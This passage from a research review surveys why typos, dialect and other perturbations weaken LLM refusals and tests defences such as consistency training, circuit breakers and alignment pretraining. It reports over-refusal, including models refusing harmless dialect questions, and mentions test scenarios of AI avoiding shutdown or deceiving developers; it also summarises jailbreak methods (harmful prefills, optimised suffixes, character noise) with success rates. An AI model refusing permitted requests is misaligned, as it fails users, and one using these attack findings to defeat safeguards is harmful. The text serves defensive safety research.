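| BART, news | Typos and deleted words | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BART, news | Synonyms | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| BART, news | Paraphrase | 8.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B, biomedical | Typos and deleted words | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B, biomedical | Synonyms | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, biomedical | Paraphrase | 24.2% | 22.2% | 9.0% |

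S²R² did best on paraphrases here, but other measures were less favourable. On Mistral, its summaries of clean and misspelled articles differed slightly more in meaning than those of the other two methods. On a small T5 model, by contrast, typos changed the overlap score by 32% under S²R² and 5% under SMART, but the S²R² summaries stayed much closer in meaning than SMART's.

A larger problem is that the comparison includes only three methods, all designed for robustness. Without results for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it can't show how much any of them helps. Li and colleagues also tested only summarisation, so their results aren't direct evidence about refusals.

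### Answering the altered prompt like the clean one

A developer who adds misspelled prompts to the training data also needs good answers to them. Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the target for the altered one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on jailbreaks and on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong).

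They compared two versions. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the altered one, and y the model's answer to x before the new training. Output matching trains the model to give y in response to x′ by minimising

−log p(y | x′).

Activation matching leaves the answer out and trains the model's internal state on x′ to resemble its original state on x, by minimising

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. Irpan and colleagues applied this only to the ending that the two prompts share, because training at every position made the model behave erratically. In a misspelled request, the shared ending would start after the last typo and would always include the chat-template tokens at the end. Since signals of refusal tend to appear at those tokens, activation matching might suit typos rather well. Irpan and colleagues report no results for typos, however.

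Their jailbreaks made much larger changes, such as asking the model to play a role, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the clean request and answered the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, output matching cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. These are the averages over two benchmarks of attacks and two of harmless prompts:

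| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output matching was much safer, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts, of which there were only 191. Researchers had written these prompts to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The increase in refusals isn't surprising, because every training target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data, which is standard practice, would fix the problem. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

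Training on more refusal examples can make a model refuse more harmless prompts while barely improving safety. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 3% of harmful AdvBench requests after training with 256 plain refusals, and with 1% after 2,048. Over the same range, the share of harmless prompts it answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 48% to 16%. When the examples gave reasons for refusing but left out the refusal itself, the model answered 71% of the harmless prompts after 1,024 examples and complied with 3% of the harmful requests.

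Training a model to match its outputs on two prompts doesn't necessarily make it process them more alike. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the internal states for the clean and altered prompts further apart. Activation matching brought them closer but barely raised the probability of the target answers. Both methods reduced sycophancy, so a model can apparently become more consistent in different ways.

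Consistency training copies the model's existing behaviour, so if a model already complies with a harmful request in standard spelling, the training would teach it to comply with the misspelled copy too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests the model had refused. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later evidence that the method can worsen misalignment a model already has. It also mentions a use closer to the persona studies, in which researchers applied consistency training to stop a model drifting from its persona.

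### Fine-tuning on dialect

Kondapally and colleagues applied much the same idea to dialect. They recorded the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the standard English version of each tweet, and used LoRA to train the model to give the same scores to the African American English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, as it had when producing the training scores, the gap between the dialects shrank for only half of the 12 traits, and the paper is inconsistent about which half. When the model rated both versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, so even the partial improvement didn't carry over reliably to side-by-side rating.

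As a side effect, the training also made the model refuse less often. Before training, it declined to rate 42% of the tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, usually because it treated the task as profiling people. Afterwards, it declined 5.5% and 2.9%. Every training target was a set of scores, so the model seems to have learned to give scores as well as to make them more equal. Similarly, every target in output matching was a refusal, and the model refused too much.

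It is debatable whether a model should rate strangers' intelligence from their tweets, and these weren't refusals of dangerous requests. But anyone who fine-tunes a model to treat dialects equally should check that it still refuses what they want it to refuse.

Fine-tuning has had clearer success in teaching models to handle dialect in ordinary conversation. In *DialectLLM* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on dialogues in dialect raised first-turn accuracy from 30% to about 90%. The test dialogues centred on words that did not appear in the training set. On one task, Qwen reached 47% with 1.2% of the available examples and 93% with 10%. The tests used the same formats as the training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

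In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how models handle dialect at an earlier stage of training. They further pretrained three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. They tested the models on language-understanding questions in standard English and on similar questions rewritten in African American English, which wasn't one of their three target varieties.

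| Model | Standard English, before → after | African American English, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 |

The gap between standard English and the dialect shrank or closed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect. Gemma became worse at both, and its gap shrank because its standard English declined more, so the gap alone doesn't show whether a model improved.

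Painter and colleagues also tried rewriting the training replies in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Qwen then scored between 52.9 and 58.3 on the African American English test, well below the 65.6 it reached with ordinary replies. The two sets of training data differed in other ways too, but this approach is unlikely to help refusals much anyway, because it teaches a model to write in dialect rather than to keep refusing when the prompt is in dialect. None of their benchmarks measured refusal.

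A safety dataset whose only dialect examples are harmful requests could make a model refuse more harmless requests from people who speak the dialect. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic published in September, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless comprehension questions in the dialect and none in standard Arabic. No other model refused any of the questions. The refusals cited restrictions on cyber content and came with no output tokens, so a filter outside the model may have produced them. Whether it was the model or a filter, ordinary Iraqi vocabulary seems to have set off a safeguard. Training on harmless examples in dialect is the natural way to teach either one not to refuse such questions.

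### Starting badly and recovering

Qi and colleagues corrupt the reply in their safety recovery examples and leave the request unchanged. Each of the 256 examples has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model is given x and the first k tokens of h, and is trained to continue with r.

To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in harmless prompts x′ with the model's own original answers y′. The full training objective was to minimise the average of

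−0.2 · log p(r | x, h₁…h_k) − 0.8 · log p(y′ | x′).

In half of the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The formula treats the harmful opening as text the model has already read, so training never rewards the model for writing it. This matters because training models to produce wrong answers did much more damage than training them on noisy inputs.

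The training made Llama 2's chat model differ much more from its base model in the later tokens of a harmful answer. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
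| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training lowered general quality only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the Llama model's answers 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it. Further fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced the new model's safety less than the original model's, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

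The results for harmful starts are impressive but unsurprising, because starts of 5 to 40 tokens are well within the range used in training. The other attacks test transfer better, since the training included neither optimised strings nor unusual sampling settings. On HEx-PHI, the training eliminated 93% of the successes from five-token starts, 79% of those from varied sampling and 50% of those from optimised strings.

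Qi and colleagues did not test typos. I expect recovery training to help with the part of the noise effect that comes from repeated tries, because it did very well against varied sampling. It might help less when a typo hides the cue for refusing, since all the harmful requests in its training data were correctly spelled.

Irpan and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies in future work. The model would read an altered prompt and part of its own bad answer, then switch to the answer it gives to the clean prompt. This would address both coverage and depth.

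### Better ordering without altered examples

Some of the benefit of these methods may be available without augmentation. The curriculum study by Kumar and colleagues used ordinary requests and ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and changed only the order and manner of training. To rank a pair by difficulty, they compared the untrained model's own reply with each of the two:

m = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply.

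A pair with a high m is easy because the model already favours the safe reply. Training went from easy to hard pairs in three stages. Harder pairs were gradually added to the pool within each stage, and progress in each new stage was measured relative to the model from the previous one.

Harmful responses on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. On Qwen3 8B, attacks that supplied a harmful start succeeded 23.5% of the time instead of 60.0%, even though training included no harmful starts. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, which no study that trained on refusals alone achieved.

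Kumar and colleagues also checked whether safety extended to kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for common categories. The researchers say the gain was largest where training coverage was thinnest, which is true in percentage points, but the relative reductions were almost identical, at 75% and 73%. The method therefore seems to help rare and common categories about equally, proportionally speaking.

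The main experiments included no typos, but the study still sets a useful standard for augmentation. Training that adds misspelled requests or bad starts should beat a well-ordered version of the same training without them. Nobody seems to have published that comparison yet.

### Learning to refuse odd-looking text

Adversarial training goes further than ordinary augmentation by searching for changes that make the model fail and training on those. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal states instead of its input. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* tested a version of Zephyr 7B that had learned to refuse harmful requests followed by optimised strings of 20 tokens. The tests instead used random strings of 5 to 50 characters. A random string of 25 characters was about as long, in tokens, as the training strings.

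The protection extended to random strings of about that length or somewhat longer, but faded for shorter ones. Image classifiers usually show the reverse, with adversarial training protecting only against changes no larger than those used in training. The pattern is also odd if the model had learned to ignore the noise, because a short string should be easier to ignore than a long one.

The researchers then added random strings to 80 harmless prompts. The longer the string, the more often the model refused, until the effect levelled off at around 25 characters. Many of the replies were the exact refusal used in the adversarial training, "Sorry, I can't do that."

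A small extension of the threshold picture explains both results. Suppose the model refuses when

a · harm(x) + b · oddness(x) > c,

where harm(x) measures how harmful the request seems and oddness(x) how strange the text looks. Adversarial training can stop the model from complying by increasing either a or b. If every odd-looking example in the training data is harmful, increasing b never causes a mistake there, so training has no reason to avoid it. But a model with a large b will refuse odd-looking harmless requests too. Longer strings look odder, so it will refuse more of both kinds as the strings grow, and a short string may not look odd enough to push a harmful request over the cutoff.

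So at least part of the apparent robustness was probably over-refusal. Training on typos could cause the same problem. A model trained on thousands of misspelled harmful requests and no misspelled harmless ones could achieve a very low attack success rate by refusing any request with typos. This would most harm people writing in a second language or in a dialect.

Harmless noisy examples remove the shortcut, because a large b then causes mistakes during training. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* recommends adding them. Consistency training would make them easy to produce, since the model's helpful answer to the clean prompt can be the target for the noisy copy. Harmless clean examples, which Qi and colleagues included, wouldn't be enough, because they never show the model odd-looking text that it should answer.

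### Perturbations absent from training

There is little evidence that training on some kinds of perturbation protects a model against new kinds. After Lin and colleagues trained Vicuna to handle a stray space, punctuation marks in the same place still bypassed its refusals. Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks but reported one combined score, so the drop in Gemini's score could come mostly from the familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a model on news and tested it on biomedical articles, S²R² still did best on typos and paraphrases, but the test changed only the subject of the articles, not the kinds of perturbation.

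Training on responses that start badly and then recover has the best record, because the resulting model resisted attacks that weren't in its training data. This is likely because many attacks work by getting the model past the opening of a refusal, so a model that can recover later resists all of them to some extent. Altered prompts have no such common feature, so learning that "capitall" means "capital" teaches a model nothing about Shanghainese.

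Zheng and colleagues found that models treat unusual token splits much like spelling mistakes, so training on one might well help with the other. I expect training on typos to do little for dialect, because dialect also changes grammar and vocabulary.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle whether training on one kind of perturbation helps with others. Researchers would fine-tune four copies of one model on harmful and harmless requests, one copy each for typos, varied token splits, dialect and clean text. They would then test every copy on all four kinds of input. If the typo-trained copy refused more harmful requests in dialect than the clean-text copy did, without refusing more harmless ones, the benefit of training on typos would have carried over to dialect.

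## Trials of changing internal representations or earlier training

Training on altered prompts covers only the alterations a developer thought to include. Researchers have also tried two methods that might not require developers to anticipate each alteration. One changes the model's activations, which may be similar for many spellings of the same request. The other teaches the desired behaviour during pretraining, alongside a far wider range of text than fine-tuning provides.

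Hardly any of these trials used misspelled text. The researchers tested these disturbances instead:

| Method | What it changes | What researchers disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Activations during harmful replies | The request, the start of the reply and activations; later, random characters |
| Latent adversarial training | Refusal when activations shift | The request and the start of the reply |
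| Any-Depth Alignment | Nothing in the weights; it checks the reply as the model writes | The request, the start of the reply and later fine-tuning |
| Zeroth-order refinement | Weights, after safety training | Weights and activations |
| Alignment pretraining | Pretraining text | Later fine-tuning and small details of question format |
| Persona pretraining | Pretraining text | Later fine-tuning, the chat template, the refusal direction and the request |
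| Conditional pretraining | The model's design and its pretraining | Text added to the request, and activations |

A behaviour that survives one of these disturbances may still not survive typos. The evidence that it would is weakest when the disturbance changed the model's weights rather than the request.

### Circuit breakers

Many different requests can lead to the same harmful reply. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to disrupt the activations that occur when a model writes harmful text, so that developers wouldn't have to anticipate every request.

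Training starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen and the other gets a LoRA correction. Both read harmful text and ordinary conversations. If h₀(x) stands for the frozen model's activations on text x and h(x) for the other copy's, training on harmful text minimises

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the activations away from the ones that produced harmful text until the two are at right angles. On ordinary text, it minimises the distance ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ to preserve normal behaviour. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful text and ends with the two goals weighted equally. When the finished model starts a harmful answer, its activations should no longer support the continuation, and the answer should break down.

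A model that already refuses harmful requests produces little harmful activity to work on, so for such models the researchers deleted the requests from the training text and kept only the harmful answers. This matters for typos because what the model learns from those examples can't depend on how a request is spelled.

Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The success rate of one attack, which used other languages, fell from 34.1% to 7.3% on Mistral and from 19.3% to 3.5% on Llama. General ability dropped by less than 1%, but over-refusal rose. On real user prompts from WildChat, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Protection was weaker against kinds of harm unlike those in the training text.

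The original results probably overstated how much protection the method gives against the strongest attacks. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated a test in which the attacker edits the numbers that represent each token, with no limit on the size of the edits. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. The improved attack reached 100% on both, though much of that came from counting 20 replies per request. With one reply, it reached 57% and 52%.

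Schwinn and Geisler call this attack unrealistically strong for commercial models, whose users can't edit those numbers. It also defeated every undefended model they tried. They briefly mention outside tests, still under way at the time, in which changes to spacing got past circuit breakers. Those tests are more relevant to small perturbations, but Schwinn and Geisler give no success rate for them.

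### Circuit breakers under character noise

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* is the one direct test of these methods on scattered character changes. It used the same two models, with 25 noisy copies of each request. These are the compliance rates, averaged over replaced, inserted and deleted characters:

| Model | Clean request, one reply | Character noise, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 35.6% |
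| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 13.5% | 33.2% |

Circuit breakers lowered compliance so much that both protected models complied less often with noisy requests than the unprotected models did with clean ones. But noise still raised Mistral's compliance by 19.7 points, almost as much as the 20.4 points it added without circuit breakers.

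In the threshold picture, converting each rate p to z = Φ⁻¹(p), as for the text classifiers, shows how far noise moved the average request relative to the cutoff. On Mistral the shift was 0.67 standard deviations both with and without circuit breakers, and on Llama it was 0.32 with them and 0.35 without. Circuit breakers seem to have moved harmful requests further from the cutoff without much changing the shift caused by noise. Part of that shift comes from having 25 tries instead of one, and the calculation assumes normally distributed scores, so the near-perfect match on Mistral may be a coincidence.

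Even so, the result counts against the idea that a method acting on replies works equally well however the request is written. Perhaps a misspelled request also changes the activations during the reply enough to weaken the circuit breaker.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations instead of its input text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied a targeted form of it to refusals in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

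Let f(x) be the activations that a harmful request x produces partway through the network. The method repeats two steps. First, it looks for a change δ, no larger than a set limit ε, that makes a harmful answer y⁻ as likely as possible by minimising

−log p(y⁻ | f(x) + δ).

Then it holds δ in place and trains the weights to give a refusal y⁺ anyway, by minimising

−log p(y⁺ | f(x) + δ).

The researchers changed activations in four layers, and only at the prompt tokens. To preserve general ability, they also trained on ordinary conversations, or penalised departures from the original model's predictions on those conversations.

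A typo also shifts activations at the prompt's tokens. If x′ is the misspelled copy of a prompt x and ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ is smaller than ε, training against the worst shift of size ε ought to help with the typo's shift, which would be smaller or less harmful. But typos often change the number of tokens, so the two sets of activations don't line up. When David and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed, activations still rotated by roughly 50 degrees at the typo. It is not known whether such a shift falls within ε, and the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues included no typos.

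They did include several kinds of attack. These are some of the success rates on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With latent training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful start supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Optimised string added | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The last column also includes adversarial training on the numbers that represent input tokens, so latent training can't take all the credit.

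The full method used about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, but less than 1/700 as much as R2D2, the adversarial training behind the Zephyr model that refused odd-looking text. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones, down from 100%. On Llama 2, the share fell from 97.6% to 96.2%. Those requests contained no random noise, so the test could not show whether the model had become more likely to refuse strange text.

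### Checking the reply as it develops

*Any-Depth Alignment* does not change the model's weights. It builds on the finding that inserting the marker for the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply often makes a model refuse. In one version of the method, software pauses the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation so far. It inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and resumes the reply.

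The other version inserts the marker and applies a linear probe to the activations there, without generating the extra text. The probe was trained on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. Across model families, it classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. A probe at the last token of the reply did clearly worse, so information about harm that is otherwise spread through the text seems to be concentrated at the marker.

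With the probe, refusal rates stayed close to 100% even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained on safety recovery examples refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens. The average success rate of attacks on the request itself fell from over 50% to below 3%. The probe rarely stopped harmless replies on standard benchmarks. Each check needs one additional pass through the model, whereas the version that writes a continuation needs up to 20 more tokens.

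None of this work tested misspelled requests, but the approach looks promising for them. Fine-tuned models tend to answer in fluent, standard text even when the question looks odd, so the check would mostly read clean text. It would also read activations further from the typos, which have been found to disturb a probe most when it reads activations close to them.

The method can't check a reply until part of it has been generated. In the researchers' measurements, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily right after the prompt and separated only as the reply grew. A harmful answer that fits into one sentence could be finished before the first check. The method also protects only dispositions whose failure a probe can detect in the reply, and dangerous instructions are easier to detect than a slight drift in persona.

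### Safety that tolerates noisy weights

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances inside the model, such as storing its weights with fewer digits. They argue that ordinary safety training can stop at a point where refusals work well but a slight change in the weights makes them fail.

Their remedy adds a short stage of zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the direction of improvement without computing a gradient. It shifts all the selected weights by a small random amount, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures again. For weights θ, a random direction v and a small step β, the estimate is

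g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β · v.

The weights then move towards the side with the lower loss. Because the method measures the loss around the current weights, it favours places where nearby weights also behave safely. The researchers define the remaining fragility as

E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

the average rise in loss when random noise of size ρ disturbs the weights. They prove that one suitably small step can reduce this quantity in expectation, provided that the loss is smooth and ordinary training has already reached a point where its gradient is zero.

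In the main experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then refined the layers in which disturbances weakened safety most. These are the success rates of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark:

| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Four-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
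| Four-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. Refinement added a point or two in several cases. It increased training time by only 13% and used a third of the memory. Ten refinement steps also worked better than ten more steps of ordinary training. The measures of usefulness were general benchmarks and how well the model predicts text, neither of which counts refusals of harmless requests.

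The method might also help against typos. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, compressing Llama 3 made character noise much more effective, possibly because both disturbances reduce the same safety margin. If so, widening the margin for one might help with the other. However, noise in the weights affects every request slightly, while a typo in a key word may affect one request severely. The method's gains are small even on the disturbances it was designed for, so it would probably make little difference when a typo has removed the cue for refusing.

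### Examples of well-behaved AI in pretraining

If elasticity draws models back towards their pretraining behaviour, developers could try to improve that behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens and varying what the text said about AI.

For one model, the researchers added invented articles, stories and textbook passages in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents picked it 9% of the time. On scenarios that no added document had covered, the rates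 were 40% and 6%.

The effect of the documents persisted after both models went through the same fine-tuning on over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents.

However, the safety examples in that training mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. The test concerned the AI's own conduct, so the comparison was indirect. An ordinary model fine-tuned on examples of good conduct by AI might have closed much of the gap.

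The researchers varied the form of the input only slightly, averaging over eight question formats that swapped the order of the answers or replaced a label such as "Answer:" with "Response:". The scenarios stayed in standard English, and choosing between two listed options is quite different from refusing a misspelled request.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so developers don't have to restart from scratch. Average scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most four points.

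### Values and refusals after persona pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further by adding comments in the assistant's voice to pretraining documents. They used about 10% of the documents, including all those that a classifier rated harmful and a similar amount of harmless text. They inserted a short first-person comment at a random point in each, preceded by a special marker that would later open the assistant's turn in conversations. Another model wrote the comments, judging the text up to that point against a written set of values.

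The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, and some not at all. All received the same fine-tuning. In moral dilemmas unlike the training material, models trained on the comments throughout chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them only in the final stage. But the final-stage models resisted attacks at least as well.

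The researchers then trained the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models' values weakened, but those with comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. For refusals, early comments gave no clear protection, and success rates for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. Replaying a little safety data takes far fewer resources than changing pretraining, and in this experiment it was more effective at preserving refusals.

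The test closest to a small input perturbation replaced the special marker in the chat template with the ordinary word "assistant" and left the user's message unchanged. Resistance to attacks broke down in all the models, but their values barely changed. Erasing the refusal direction also destroyed that resistance, but the models with early comments remained ahead on values.

This suggests that dispositions from pretraining depend less on the exact form of the input, though values may have seemed sturdier than refusals partly because their test gave them fewer chances to fail. For values, the researchers offered fixed answers and compared the probabilities the model gave them. For refusals, the model had to write its own replies, and the usual scoring counted the refusal as undone if any of five replies complied.

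Minder and colleagues found no large rise in over-refusal. In smaller versions of the experiment, the models refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 33.2% for SafeLM, an existing model with safety training in its pretraining. The comments lengthened the training text by only 0.55%, though another model had to write them for 51.4 million documents. The larger models that received comments in the final stage lost a little general ability.

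Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had less success with a smaller intervention in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent work. The model scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. But then training it on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples removed the advantage.

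The documents contained roughly 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so even the initial comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using documents. They also came after ordinary pretraining had ended. Minder and colleagues spread many more comments through pretraining, and either the amount or the timing could explain why the comments' effect lasted longer. Evidently, data described as "pretraining data" doesn't always have a lasting effect.

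### A control channel separate from the text

An ordinary model must infer both what to discuss and how to behave from one stream of text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, pretrained a model with a separate channel for information about how to behave.

Their simplest example is a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source, the model's prediction for the next token is

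p(next | text) = Σ_f p(next | text, f) · p(f | text).

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which whoever writes the text can influence. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to change how the model continues. If the developer supplies f separately, the calculation no longer includes this estimate.

The largest model, Mancelle-3B, uses 844 features in place of one source label. During pretraining, a separate part of the network received features describing the upcoming passage and passed them to the part that generates text. Information couldn't flow the other way, so text in the prompt can't overwrite this control signal. Splicing documents together made the preceding text less informative, which encouraged the model to rely on the signal. In normal use, the model predicts its own features, and a developer can adjust them.

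To test this, the researchers steered models to express a chosen concept and let an attacker add a suffix meant to remove it without spoiling the reply. They set the new channel either from example texts or from a one-sentence description. For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a model of similar size, to follow the same kind of control in its prompt. These were the results under three attacks of increasing strength:

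| Control | Strength kept against suffixes from an automated search | Concepts lost to a specially trained attacker | Strength kept against freely optimised numerical suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained channel, set from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pretrained channel, set from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Fine-tuned to follow an instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Fine-tuned to follow a list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

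Under the weakest attack, plain prompting kept 26% of its strength on Qwen 2.5 3B and 19% on SmolLM3 3B. Training a separate LoRA correction for each concept was also among the most brittle methods, so fine-tuning didn't guarantee robustness. But the better of the two models fine-tuned to follow controls in the prompt came within seven points of the better pretrained model and within three of the other pretrained model. Since the models also differed in their design and pretraining data, a gap of that size is weak evidence on whether control has to begin in pretraining.

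The difference between the models was much larger under stronger attacks. The trained attacker removed about 45% of the concepts from the model fine-tuned on instructions, compared with 3% to 5% from Mancelle. Numerical suffixes, which no ordinary user could type, reduced the fine-tuned models' control by more than half. A weak test can therefore make this kind of fine-tuning look almost as robust as pretraining when it isn't.

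A smaller experiment compared a 400-million-parameter version of the new design with an ordinary model of about the same size, trained on the same data. After attacks on the input, the new design scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. Differences in training data are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, but the two models still differed in both network design and pretraining method.

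The protection didn't extend to attacks inside the network. Adding a direction to the activations weakened Mancelle's control about as much as it weakened other steering methods, and an attack that could also write into 14 of its layers removed most of the control. Mancelle's general performance was slightly lower than Pythia's (35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU). The researchers attribute this to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Labelling the text used 5% to 10% of the computing budget, but without the repetition it would need about half as much computation as pretraining. The tests measured fluency and instruction following but not over-refusal.

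They also did not include typos, but some effects follow from the design. If a developer fixes a persona through the separate channel, a misspelling in the user's message can't alter that setting. Refusal is harder because a model should refuse some requests and answer others, so the decision to turn refusal on has to be based on the misspelled request. If the model makes that decision by predicting its own features from the text, typos could still affect the prediction.
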